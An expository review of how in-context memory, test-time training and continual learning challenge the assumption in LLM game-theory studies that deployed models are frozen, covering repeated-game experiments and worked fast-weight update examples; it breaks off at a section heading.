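# Continual Learning, Test-Time Training and the Assumption That Deployed Language Models Are Frozen

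## What a frozen model is and why game studies assume one

A large language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its response to an input depends on its weights, which are numbers inside the network. Training runs text and feedback through the network and adjusts billions of weights a little at a time so that the outputs score better. The weights normally stay the same after training ends. A model whose weights do not change while people use it is called a frozen model.

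Researchers often study how language models behave towards each other, or towards people, by having them play games in the economist's sense, which are small, exactly specified situations where each player picks an action and the combination of actions determines what each player gets. These studies usually treat the model as frozen and assume that the model tested is the one customers use. Several techniques now put that assumption in doubt. Some update weights in the middle of a task, some let a model keep learning from one task to the next, and some retrain a deployed model on data from its live users. Some of these techniques weaken the assumption more than others.

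### Weights, context and policy

The context is the text a model can read when it produces its next output: the instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes or documents the surrounding software has fetched. A frozen model's weights are the same in every conversation, but its context differs between conversations and grows during each one.

Game theory has a word for what weights and context jointly determine. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each history the agent has seen. The usual notation is

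π_θ(action | history)

where θ stands for the weights and the bar means "given". For a language model the history is the context and the action is a string of tokens, the word fragments in which the model reads and writes. The network produces one token at a time, so the probability of an action *a* made of tokens a₁ to a_K, after a history *h*, is a product:

π_θ(a | h) = p_θ(a₁ | h) × p_θ(a₂ | h, a₁) × … × p_θ(a_K | h, a₁, …, a_{K−1})

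When the rules ask for a single-letter answer, only the first factor matters. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same history should lead to the same action. At higher temperatures, the action can differ between runs.

A fixed policy can still produce very different actions. Tit for tat, a well-known strategy for repeated games, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. This rule never changes, yet in a ten-round game it cooperates every round with an opponent who always cooperates, and defects in the last nine rounds against one who always defects. A frozen model also follows a fixed rule, though one far too large to write down. A change in a player's behaviour during a game therefore does not show whether its weights changed.

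Game studies often build the frozen assumption into their notation. *CORE* (Pandey, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures how varied the language is in 5,760 dialogues generated between pairs of openly available models. It describes each utterance as a draw from P(u_t | u_<t, m), where t is the turn number, u_<t is the dialogue so far and m is the agent speaking. The agent has no turn index because it is the same agent at every turn. A player that learned during the dialogue would need one, written m_t, or θ_t in the notation above.

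### From training to deployment

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that test results stop being valid once a model keeps learning. It describes the present routine as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. During training, the developer periodically saves the weights as a checkpoint. The developer picks one checkpoint and stops adjusting it. Evaluators, in the company or at a government institute, then test that checkpoint. The developer then loads copies of it onto servers and sends customers' requests to them. Conversations with these copies do not change the weights. The developer may collect feedback from users and train a successor on it, but the successor is a new checkpoint and goes through the steps again.

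Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, commits in its documentation for programmers not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, and to release any updated version under a new ID. In the same documentation, it warns that the serving infrastructure around the weights, such as the router that directs requests, can change while the ID stays the same. It also warns that for models before the 4.6 generation, some short names only point to the most recent dated version, so two researchers who use the same name months apart may be testing different weights.

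Snapshot evaluation means testing one checkpoint and applying the result to the system in use. This is reasonable under the four-step routine, because the checkpoint and the system in use have the same weights.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Researchers most often use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

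| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

When the game is played once, defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

Repetition changes the game because each player can base its choice on what happened before. Over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 30 points each, while two who always defect earn 10 each. If both know that round ten is the last, they still defect throughout. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both defect there. Cooperating in round nine therefore can't change what happens in round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies back to round one. The result can be different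 when the end is uncertain. Suppose that another round follows each one with probability δ, and that the opponent plays grim trigger, cooperating until the other side defects once and then defecting forever. Always cooperating is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now is worth 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is ½ or more.

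That threshold holds only against grim trigger. Against a player who always cooperates, defection yields a higher payoff than cooperation at any δ. Good play depends on the other player's policy, which can be inferred only from the moves.

### A study of GPT-4 and its contemporaries

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in games of this kind: OpenAI's GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. Each game lasted ten rounds, with the temperature set to 0. In each round, a script wrote the rules, the moves so far and a question into a prompt, and the model answered with one letter, J or F. These neutral labels were meant to avoid words like "defect". The script then added both players' moves and scores to the prompt for the next round. The model could learn about its opponent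 only from the prompt.

The weights, the sampling settings and, in most runs, the length of the game stayed fixed. The researchers varied the game, using 144 two-player, two-action games from six families. They also varied the wording and the opponent, which was either another model or a short hand-written program. GPT-4 did best overall, earning 85% of the points it could have earned if both players had done what was best for it.

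The best-known result is GPT-4's play in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0, in the same order as the 5, 3, 1 and 0 above. One hand-written opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine, finishing with 90 points to its opponent's 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated from the second round on, it would have scored 72 and its opponent 82. Defecting therefore gained GPT-4 18 points but lowered the pair's total by 54. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperated and against a copy of itself. This pattern of play looks very much like grim trigger.

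Akata and colleagues then tested whether the pattern would persist when they changed the game. They shuffled the order of the options, swapped the letters, paid in dollars or coins instead of points, added two cover stories and lengthened the game. GPT-4 stayed unforgiving in nearly every variant, and joint cooperation rose above a tenth of rounds in only two, both paid in coins. GPT-4 also did not change its play in the last round or when the probability that the game would continue (δ in the calculation above) changed, whereas people tend to cooperate more when future rounds are likely. Information about the opponent did change its play. GPT-4 began to cooperate again when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, but it defected in every round when told outright that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate.

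GPT-4 showed a different weakness in a second game, the Battle of the Sexes. Both players earn something only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one, and people often settle this by taking turns. When its partner alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred, and the two matched in half the rounds. When asked, it could predict the alternation correctly from round five, and it started taking turns once the prompt made it predict its partner's move before choosing its own. When 195 people played against GPT-4, the same prompt raised their scores in this game but barely changed them in the prisoner's dilemma.

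The paper concludes that models have behavioural signatures stable enough to support a behavioural game theory of machines. Describing GPT-4 as unforgiving, as one might describe a person's temperament, makes sense only if there is one lasting GPT-4 to have the trait. There was one for the duration of the experiments. But a first version of the paper, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, appeared in May 2023, nearly two years before the journal accepted it, and all five models date from 2023 or earlier. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the models people use in 2026, though the experimental design is still useful.

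### A freeze stated outright

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* that their agents did not change during the reported evaluation, which most game studies leave the reader to assume. They entered five agents on a shared platform for games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, and collected 298,357 complete games over 15 days in August 2026. Each agent combined fixed economic rules with calls to Claude Sonnet 5. A checking step rejected illegal moves, and a fallback rule supplied a legal move when the model's answer was missing or unusable. The researchers revised the agents by hand during development, then stopped. They write that no outcome updated any model parameter, prompt route, policy rule or fallback rule during the evaluation.

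That list rightly includes more than the weights, because in an agent of this kind θ fixes only the behaviour that comes from the language model. Changing the routing, which determines when the program calls Claude and with what prompt, would alter the agent's play without changing any weights.

The main experiment compared two versions of each agent, one with access to a structured description of how the opponent was behaving and one without. The models were frozen because, if either version had kept improving from its results, nobody could have separated the effect of the description from the effect of practice. The informed version scored 2.5 percentile points higher in bargaining and 1.9 higher in negotiation, but 1.5 lower in persuasion. In a second persuasion trial, where the description could also change the message or purchase the agent submitted, the informed version was 5.9 points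 ahead over the first 334 games. All of the 95% intervals include zero, so the advantage is unproven.

Akata and colleagues reset the prompt between games for a similar reason, so that GPT-4 would not carry anything over. They could not reset the human players, so they randomised the order of the games for them instead. Experimenters like frozen players because repeated games are then repeated samples of one policy, and averages over them describe that policy. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, however, only their five agents were frozen. Their opponents were a mix of other entrants, and the rankings changed as those entrants kept playing.

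### The frozen-policy view as an argument

The frozen-policy view is the assumption that a deployed model follows the same fixed policy that was tested. The reasoning has three steps.

1. Weights do not change in use.
2. With fixed weights, behaviour in a new interaction comes from the policy that was tested.
3. So suitable test games predict deployed behaviour.

Step 1 is a factual claim about how developers run their systems, and it may be false for a particular product. Step 2 is close to true by definition. If the policy assigns probabilities for every possible history and depends only on θ and that history, then θ already determines what the model will do in untested situations. The exception is that a product also contains routers, filters and fallback rules, which can change while the weights stay the same.

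The word "suitable" in step 3 is important because a test reveals the policy only on the histories that came up. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 never defected in the prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-4 cooperated with both of them in every round. A tester who had used only those two opponents would have concluded that GPT-4 was a dependable cooperator. They would have missed the rest of its rule, which was already in the weights but showed only when an opponent defected, even once.

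The kinds of change discussed in later sections affect different steps of this argument. In-context adaptation, a change in behaviour caused by what is in the context, does not affect steps 1 and 2. It makes step 3 harder to satisfy, because a long history or a store of old notes can make the context very different from any in the test.

Test-time training updates some weights on the input being processed, usually with a reset afterwards. This contradicts step 1 during the task, but something like step 2 can still hold. Let U be the update rule, the procedure that turns experience into a change of weights. After a history h, the weights are U(θ, h), and the model acts by π_{U(θ, h)}(action | h). With θ and U fixed, the distribution over actions still depends only on h. If the reset is complete, a tester can treat the weights and update rule together as one larger frozen policy, as long as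 updating is switched on during the test.

In continual learning, a model keeps what it learns from a sequence of experiences without losing earlier abilities, so its weights depend on past interactions that are not in the present context. Two copies that began identical can then read the same words and act differently, so step 2 fails along with step 1. In online training, a deployed model is repeatedly trained on data from its current users. Between updates, users interact with an ordinary frozen checkpoint, and the whole argument applies. Each update produces a different policy, while the old test results come from the previous one.

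### Four questions for sorting the cases

Labels such as "learning" and "memory" cover too many different arrangements to settle whether a test still applies. Four questions do better.

- What changes? It may be the text in the context, a file of stored notes, a small set of weights, all the weights, or the software around them.
- What signal drives the change? A model that adjusts to predict its input better is under a different pressure from one that adjusts to win points or to please users.
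- How long does the change last: one answer, one game, until the next release, or indefinitely?
- Which users or copies share it? An adjustment may stay inside one conversation, follow one customer, or reach every copy at once.

In the game where GPT-4 defected nine times, the text of the prompt changed, not the model's weights. The signal was the record of moves and scores, and the change lasted until the game ended and affected no other conversation. A new release under a new model ID changes the weights, based on whatever the developer chose to train on. That change lasts until the next release and reaches everyone who uses the ID.

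The last two questions matter most for how far a test result generalizes. A change that disappears at the end of a game can mislead a tester only about that game, and running longer or more varied games will usually expose it. If a change lasts but affects only one customer, a test on a fresh account can miss it. If it lasts and reaches every copy, a player can start a new game already changed by games its opponent never saw.

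## How a model with fixed weights still adapts

A frozen model can act differently when its context changes, for example when an opponent's last move, a running score or a note written last week is added. For each token it reads, the network computes lists of numbers, called keys and values, and caches them. To produce the next token, it compares the current position with the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. The weights fix how the network computes and compares these lists, but the numbers in them depend on the text, so different text can lead to a different action.

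### Carrying information between sessions

The cache is specific to one conversation, so whatever a model works out in context is lost when the conversation ends. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. Developers work around it in three main ways, all of which involve saving text and loading it again later.

A memory file holds short notes that the software puts into the context at the start of every session. In retrieval, the software or the model searches a larger store on disk for passages to copy into the context. In compaction, the model summarizes a conversation that has outgrown the context window (the maximum amount of text it can read at once) and continues from the summary. None of these methods changes the weights, and all three lose information because someone or something has to choose what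 to write down and what to fetch.

Let m_k be the notes an agent holds after k games. Its policy in the next game is π_θ(action | m_k, h), where h is the history of that game alone. After the game, the agent uses m_k and the game's history to write m_{k+1}. The weights θ never change, but the agent's response to a given h can change after every game.

A constructed example shows how far apart two copies can drift. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, over ten rounds. Suppose the model chooses between two plans and believes that its opponent either plays grim trigger or always defects. Its total points are then:

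| Model's plan | Against grim trigger | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the other side defects | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

If p is the probability that the opponent plays grim trigger, the cooperative plan is better when 30p + 9(1 − p) exceeds 14p + 10(1 − p), which happens when p is above 1/17, or about 6%. Copy A's notes list 20 past opponents who always defected, while Copy B's notes list 20 who played grim trigger. Both copies estimate p as (grim-trigger opponents seen + 1) / (opponents seen + 2). Copy A gets 1/22, or 4.5%, and defects, while Copy B gets 21/22 and cooperates.

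Both copies then meet a grim-trigger player. Copy A earns 14 points and its opponent 9, while copy B and its opponent earn 30 each. If copy A then writes "opponent defected in nine rounds out of ten", it may count this player as another constant defector, and its own habit of defecting may become harder to change. A better note would record that the opponent cooperated first and defected only after copy A did.

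Someone who saw only the moves could easily conclude that the two copies had different weights. Swapping their notes would show that the difference came from the notes, because each copy would then play as the other had.

### How much models adapt within a game

Experiments that put the history of play into the prompt have produced very different results. Shah, Zhu and colleagues found in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2026) that GPT-4o did not improve over 15 rounds of bidding. Bidders submitted sealed bids for a prize, and each bidder's private value for it changed at random every round. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so a bidder has to bid below its value to make a profit. With three bidders and values spread evenly from zero upwards, the equilibrium is for each to bid two-thirds of its value, and no bidder can gain by being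 the only one to deviate. Bidding two-thirds is also the best reply to rivals who all bid some larger fraction of their values, so a bidder facing overbidders could still gain by moving towards it.

The prompt contained the bidder's past values, bids, wins, prices and profits, along with everyone's bids, and instructed the model to learn from them. GPT-4o's average distance from the equilibrium bid was 25.23% of the average equilibrium bid in the first five rounds and 25.24% in the last five. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and each bidder should bid its value, the distance rose from 12.8% to 14.5%, a difference well within chance. But the feedback was poor, because values changed every round and one profit or loss was weak evidence of whether the bid was sensible.

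*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens of Game Theory* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) uses a task with a much clearer signal. Language models played a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 established strategies, in games that either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. In a further experiment, the opponent's strategy changed midway. The best model took 3.7 rounds to recover from the switch, while ten human participants took 5.4.

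In the study's abstract and results table, the model adapts at least as fast as people, but in the introduction the researchers write that models adapt more slowly. The table also gives the model a cooperation rate of 66.8% after the switch and a payoff of 4.01. A player who cooperates that often can average at most 0.668 × 3 + 0.332 × 5 = 3.66 points a round, so the two numbers cannot describe the same rounds in the stated units. Some of the recovery curves measure a return to the earlier level of cooperation, which would be a bad response to an opponent who has started defecting every time. The study is reasonable evidence that models react to a switch within a game, but it doesn't reliably show how fast or how well they adapt.

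A model may change its behaviour during a game for reasons other than its opponent's play. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) measured how often a player changed its action from one round to the next. They had four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2) play four games, with six cover stories, in 19,200 ten-round pairings. In half of the pairings, each player sent the other a short non-binding message before every move.

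Without messages, players switched action 63.8% of the time. A player who ignored the history and cooperated with a fixed probability p would switch with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half, so the history clearly affected play. But 91.5% of Qwen's players switched at every opportunity, even in a game called Harmony, where one action has a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In most of the Harmony pairs where both players alternated, both chose the same action each round. Copying the partner can't produce this, since two tit-for-tat players who open with the same move repeat it forever. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency to avoid repeating one's last answer would fit the pattern, but they did not test it.

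Messages cut the switching rate to 18.9%, and average payoffs rose in all four games. The models also responded to the partner's moves. When the researchers replayed recorded games and changed only the partner's last action and message, the effect of the message on expected switching depended on the action in all four models.

### Learning towards equilibrium

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives the strongest theoretical case that adaptation in context can lead to stable play. The agent in the main proof starts with a finite list of strategies that its opponent might be using and a probability for each. After every round it applies Bayes' rule,

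P(s | h) ∝ P(h | s) × P(s)

which raises the probability of each strategy s that predicted the observed moves well. It then draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plays a best reply to it. An ideal player would instead find the best reply to the whole mixture, but Kang argues that sampling is closer to how language models choose. The cost of sampling shrinks as the evidence builds up. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 1 − Σp_s², the chance that two independent draws differ. That bound is 0.5 for an agent split evenly between two strategies and about 0.02 for one that is 99% sure.

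If both players behave like this, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by being the only one to change. The proof assumes that the opponent's true strategy is on the list from the start, and that play will eventually distinguish it from any other strategy that calls for a different reply. The proof does not cover games such as rock-paper-scissors, and it sets no limit on how many rounds convergence takes.

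Kang then tested Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, with 20 runs per game and at least 200 rounds per run. Each run paired two fresh copies of the model, which used one of three procedures. In the first, the model chose a move directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's move before choosing its own, much as GPT-4 did in the work by Akata and colleagues. In the third, it picked the opponent's likely strategy from a short list, and ordinary code then simulated the possible replies and chose the best one.

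In rounds 190 to 200, all three procedures produced moves consistent with some equilibrium in every run of every game, except that the direct procedure scored zero in a game about selling goods of hidden quality. This is a weak test of learning, because two players who defect from the first round of a prisoner's dilemma score 100% without learning anything.

In the harder test, the agent had to reach one particular cooperative equilibrium, which the prompt described and told it to expect. The first two procedures scored 0% in all five games, and the third scored 99.5% or 100%. Kang takes this as evidence that models can sustain cooperation without the extra training that other researchers use. But the success depended on the code as well as the model, because the code did the forward planning that the model failed to do when it chose moves itself.

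### Why the results differ

| Study | Players | Rounds | What the researchers measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | GPT-4o | 15 | Distance from the equilibrium bid | No improvement |
| Singh and colleagues | Language models and ten people | 50, or a random end | Rounds to recover from a switch | 3.7 for the best model |
| Lorè and colleagues | Four models of 7–9 billion parameters | 10 | Changes of action between rounds | 63.8%, or 18.9% with messages |
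| Kang | Qwen 3.5-27B, with and without planning code | 200 or more | Late moves that match an equilibrium | Near 100% for any equilibrium; a chosen cooperative one only with the code |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the learning problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, one unexpected defection rules out many strategies at once, and the right response can be stated in one sentence. In the auction, a bidder has to infer a general rule from noisy results. Kang's planning procedure had the easiest problem, because its short list of candidate strategies included the right one.

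The studies also measure different things. A player who defects in every round does well on Kang's first measure but never switches, and switching is what Lorè and colleagues measure. Qwen's alternating players switch constantly without adapting to anyone. Only Shah and colleagues tested directly for improvement over time. They used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and Lorè and colleagues used small models, so neither result shows what the leading models of 2026 could do with the same history.

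### Whether notes could replace learning in the weights

Some people expect written notes to provide most of what others want from continual learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from early 2026, argues for this in detail. Under its proposal, a model that finishes a task writes a few short memories, which stay in its context from then on, and longer documentation, which it can search when needed. Its author already works this way and has every new Claude agent read a short file that points to fuller documents.

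The essay gives a rough budget, with invented numbers, for a one-million-token window. If a task needs 500,000 tokens, the other half is free for memories. Ten tasks a day that each add 1,000 tokens would fill that half in 50 days. By then, the essay argues, the developer will have released a better model, which can inherit the notes, compress them and perhaps read them through a longer window. If the tasks added only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days.

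On this view, memory has worked badly so far because writing good notes is hard. The model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack and how the note will affect that copy's behavior. In the author's experience, Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up notes unrelated to the task. The author suggests, without having tried it, rewarding a model for how well later copies perform with its notes, on both similar and unrelated tasks, and penalizing long notes.

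The main objection, raised by several readers in the comments, is that looking something up is different from being good at it. One of them argued that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context but cannot become a world-class player that way, however many games it reads. The same would hold for fluency in a new specialised theory, where each step depends on many others and a person has to absorb the whole before any part is much use. Notes also take up space in the context that the task needs. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* draws a related contrast with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes gradually. It reports that many researchers see language models' lack of anything like the hippocampus as a serious obstacle.

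The essay's author replied that Claude can play a newly invented game from its rules and a few examples, if imperfectly, and that notes on its mistakes should make the next copy better. The author also pointed out that people depend on long-term memory partly because they can hold so few things in mind at once, a limit that a model with a very long context does not share. It is still unclear how far improvement from notes goes before it levels off. Researchers have begun to test notes directly against weight updates, but the game studies already suggest part of an answer. A strategy for the prisoner's dilemma fits easily into a memory file, so notes may be all an agent needs to change its play there. GPT-4o had a record of every earlier round in its context and got no better at bidding, so having the information in context is not always enough.

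### What a game study has to fix or vary

When an agent has memory, its test results depend on its weights, its starting notes, how it writes and retrieves notes, and the games it has already played. Akata and colleagues excluded most of these factors by resetting the prompt between games, so their design can't show how an agent will behave after a month of use with its memory on.

Starting notes are the easiest part to control. Researchers can give every copy the same file, though even an empty file is a choice of starting condition. A better test is to run the same games with an empty file, notes from games against cooperative opponents, and notes from games against hostile ones. The differences among the three sets of results measure how much the agent's play depends on its past.

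Experiments with repeated games should test at least two history lengths. Ten rounds may be too few for a model to work out its opponent, and a result after 200 may hide what happened along the way. Researchers should also report whether the prompt contains every move or a summary, because a summary can leave out the order of events, and who defected first matters a great deal in a repeated game.

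To track an agent over many games, a researcher can copy its notes after, say, 0, 10 and 50 games, make each copy read-only, and test the agent with each one against the same set of opponents. Because the notes are text, the researcher can restart the agent from the same point as many times as needed for reliable statistics. If the agent uses retrieval, the researcher also needs to save a copy of the whole store and fix the search settings, or two runs may load different passages.

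A study that claims a model adapts to its opponent should check that the opponent caused the change in play. Researchers can take a recorded game, change only the opponent's moves, and compare the probabilities the model gives each action with the original ones. If they barely change, the model was following a pattern that depended little on the opponent, even if its play varied from round to round.

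## Test-time training, which changes weights during a task

Most designs for test-time training divide the network into slow and fast weights. The slow weights, which make up most of the network, keep their values from the developer's training. The fast weights change as the model processes text, and usually return to their starting values when the text ends. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes the fast weights as memory for one sequence, and the slow weights as the part that determines how to build and use that memory.

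Nobody supplies correct answers while a model is in use, so the training signal has to come from the input. Text provides one for free, because each token shows what should have followed the tokens before it. The process has four steps:

1. The model reads a stretch of text and makes a prediction that it can check against the text, such as what the next token is.
2. It computes a loss, a number that is lower when the prediction is better, and the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each fast weight changed slightly.
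3. It moves the fast weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, written η, sets the size of the step.
4. It processes the next stretch of text with the changed weights.

Before release, the developer usually trains the whole model with these updates switched on, so that the slow weights work well with them. Researchers call the updates made while the model reads the "inner loop" and the training of the slow weights the "outer loop".

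### One update worked out by hand

In the simplest version, the fast weights are a single matrix W. For each token, the slow weights compute a key k and a value v, as in the attention mechanism described in the previous section, and a query q with which to look things up. The aim of the update is to make W turn each key into its value. One suitable loss is

L = −⟨Wk, v⟩

where the angle brackets mean the dot product. The loss falls as Wk points more strongly in the direction of v. Written out, ⟨Wk, v⟩ is the sum of v_i W_ij k_j over all i and j, so the derivative of L with respect to W_ij is −v_i k_j. The whole gradient is the matrix −v kᵀ, and a step against it gives

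W ← W + η v kᵀ

If W starts at zero, then after n pairs it equals η(v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ). Applying it to a query gives

Wq = η[(k₁·q)v₁ + … + (kₙ·q)vₙ]

This is unnormalised linear attention over the past pairs. It compares the query with every stored key and sums the values, weighting each by how well its key matches. Standard attention also exponentiates the match scores and rescales them to sum to one.

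One program could compute the right-hand side from a list of past keys and values without changing any weights. Another could update W after each key-value pair and then discard the pair. Both would give the same output for every query, so "changing weights" and "using context" can describe the same computation. The practical difference is that the list grows with the text while W stays the same size.

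That fixed size has a cost, which shows up in a small example with η = 0.5 and W starting at zero:

| Pair written (key → value) | Rows of W afterwards | Answer to query (1, 0) | Answer to query (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) → (0, 2) | (0, 0) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) → (3, 0) | (0, 1.5) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) → (0, −2) | (0, 1.5) and (0.4, −0.8) | (0, 0.4) | (1.5, −0.8) |

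The answers are half the stored values because η is 0.5. The first two keys are at right angles, so writing the second pair leaves the answer to the first unchanged. The third key overlaps with (1, 0) by 0.6, so writing the third pair adds 0.5 × 0.6 × (0, −2) = (0, −0.6) to the answer for (1, 0), which falls from (0, 1) to (0, 0.4). This damage to a stored pair from writing a new one is called interference. In two dimensions, no third key can be at right angles to both of the others. Real models use far more dimensions, but a long text also contains far more pairs.

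Many designs instead use the squared error ½‖Wk − v‖², which gives the update W ← W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ. The extra term subtracts what W already returns for that key. In the example, it changes only the third write. The answer to the new key (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, −0.7), which is closer to the target (0, −2) than the simpler rule's (1.2, −0.4). But the answer to (1, 0) becomes (−0.36, 0.22), so the old pair fits worse than under the simpler rule. Each write also depends on the current W, so a computer can no longer calculate all the writes in parallel and add them up. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) drops the extra term during training for this reason.

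### How far the equivalence goes

The match with linear attention is exact for a single linear layer that starts at zero. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) prove a broader version for fast weights that form a small multilayer network, as long as the last layer is linear and has no bias term. This equivalence is looser because the earlier layers also change as the text comes in, so how a query matches old keys depends on what the model has read since it stored them.

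Their experiments also cast doubt on the usual description of fast weights as a store that the model searches. They retrained a language model from scratch with the sign of every update reversed, so that each step made W worse at turning keys into values. Its perplexity was 16.19, against 16.43 for the normal version. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better. The slow weights had adapted to the reversed updates. In models trained normally, extra gradient steps during use improved the fit between keys and values but made the models worse at their tasks.

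These results cover methods that train on keys and values inside a layer, but not methods that train on the final next-token loss. For the methods covered, a tester needs to know which past text a stored number depends on and when the number returns to its starting value. It matters little to the tester whether the number counts as a weight or as part of the context, and *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) treats the two as the same thing.

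### From unfamiliar images to long texts

Yu Sun and colleagues introduced the name "test-time training" in a 2020 paper on models given inputs unlike their training data. A model can train on an unlabelled image by doing a side task, such as filling in hidden parts of the image. Improving on the side task can help with the main one because both use the same internal features. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) traces the underlying idea to methods from the 1970s that fitted a new model to the nearest known examples before each prediction.

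In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues applied test-time training to ARC, a set of grid puzzles that each come with a few solved examples. Their system made altered copies of a puzzle's examples, trained on them and then attempted the puzzle. The same year, Sun and colleagues introduced TTT layers, which replace attention layers. Each layer's memory is a small model that takes a gradient step as each token arrives. Titans and Nested Learning, which the next section covers, build on these layers' key-and-value objective.

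### Training on a long text while reading it

Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. TTT-E2E, a method from Tandon and colleagues, limits attention to a window of about 8,000 tokens and relies on fast weights, which are updated during the task, to retain information from older text. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes one gradient step on its average next-token loss over those tokens. This step updates only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network. MLP layers process each token separately and store much of the information learned in training, so each updated block also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed to preserve that information.

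Ordinary training looks for weights that predict well as they are. Tandon and colleagues add an outer loop that looks for starting weights that predict well after the test-time updates, which requires computing gradients of gradients. In a toy model without attention, the updates helped only slightly without this outer loop, but with it the model performed almost as well as one with full attention.

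With 3 billion parameters, TTT-E2E predicted book text slightly better than a model with full attention and kept that advantage up to 128,000 tokens, where it also processed the prompt 2.7 times faster. But training was 3.4 times slower on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length normally used for most training.

TTT-E2E did very badly at exact recall. In a test of finding a pass key hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, the model with full attention succeeded 99% of the time and TTT-E2E 6% of the time. A model with the same short attention window but no test-time training succeeded 7% of the time, so the fast weights did not help. They had compressed the text into information useful for predicting what came next, which did not include an irrelevant pass key. An opponent's single early defection could be lost in the same way once the record of a game outgrows the window.

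Two further details affect testing. First, much of TTT-E2E's advantage appears early in the text, and some of it in the first 1,000 tokens, before any weight has changed. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can focus on the current text because later updates will handle later text. A model prepared for test-time training therefore differs from an ordinary version even before its first update, and tests of the ordinary version do not carry over to it. Second, once the model has written 1,000 tokens, it trains on those too, so in a long game its own moves and reasoning would become training data. The researchers checked this only on continuations of books, where the quality of the text remained good.

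*In-Place Test-Time Training* (In-Place TTT; Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds updates to an existing model, using the last matrix of its MLP layers as the fast weights and leaving attention alone. It uses the dot-product loss, so the update is the v kᵀ rule from the worked example, summed over chunks of text. The value is a learned mixture of nearby tokens, including ones that come after the key, so that W stores what is likely to follow. Feng, Luo and colleagues gave two copies of Qwen3-4B the same additional training on about 35 billion tokens, one with the updates and one without, and tested both on RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks in long texts. The updates raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, but lowered it from 96.6% to 96.1% at 4,000.

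Ouyang and colleagues use the same matrices, but their value is the model's own internal state at the next position. During use, the model reads the whole prompt, solves a regression on at most the last 8,192 tokens to find the best change to W, applies the change and writes its answer. RULER scores, averaged over texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, rose by 2.9 to 4.1 points on four open models. On questions about real long documents, scores rose by 5.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 for Mistral-7B.

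They also report that In-Place TTT, trained on the same data with the same computing budget, did no better on RULER than the original released model. This conflicts less with Feng and colleagues' results than it seems to, because their average gain over the same range of lengths was only about half a point, with larger gains at 64,000 tokens and beyond. They also compared In-Place TTT with a model that had received the extra training, which the released model had not. The benefit of In-Place TTT on texts of moderate length is therefore doubtful, and nobody outside the original team appears to have checked the gains on longer texts.

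### Training on rewards instead of text

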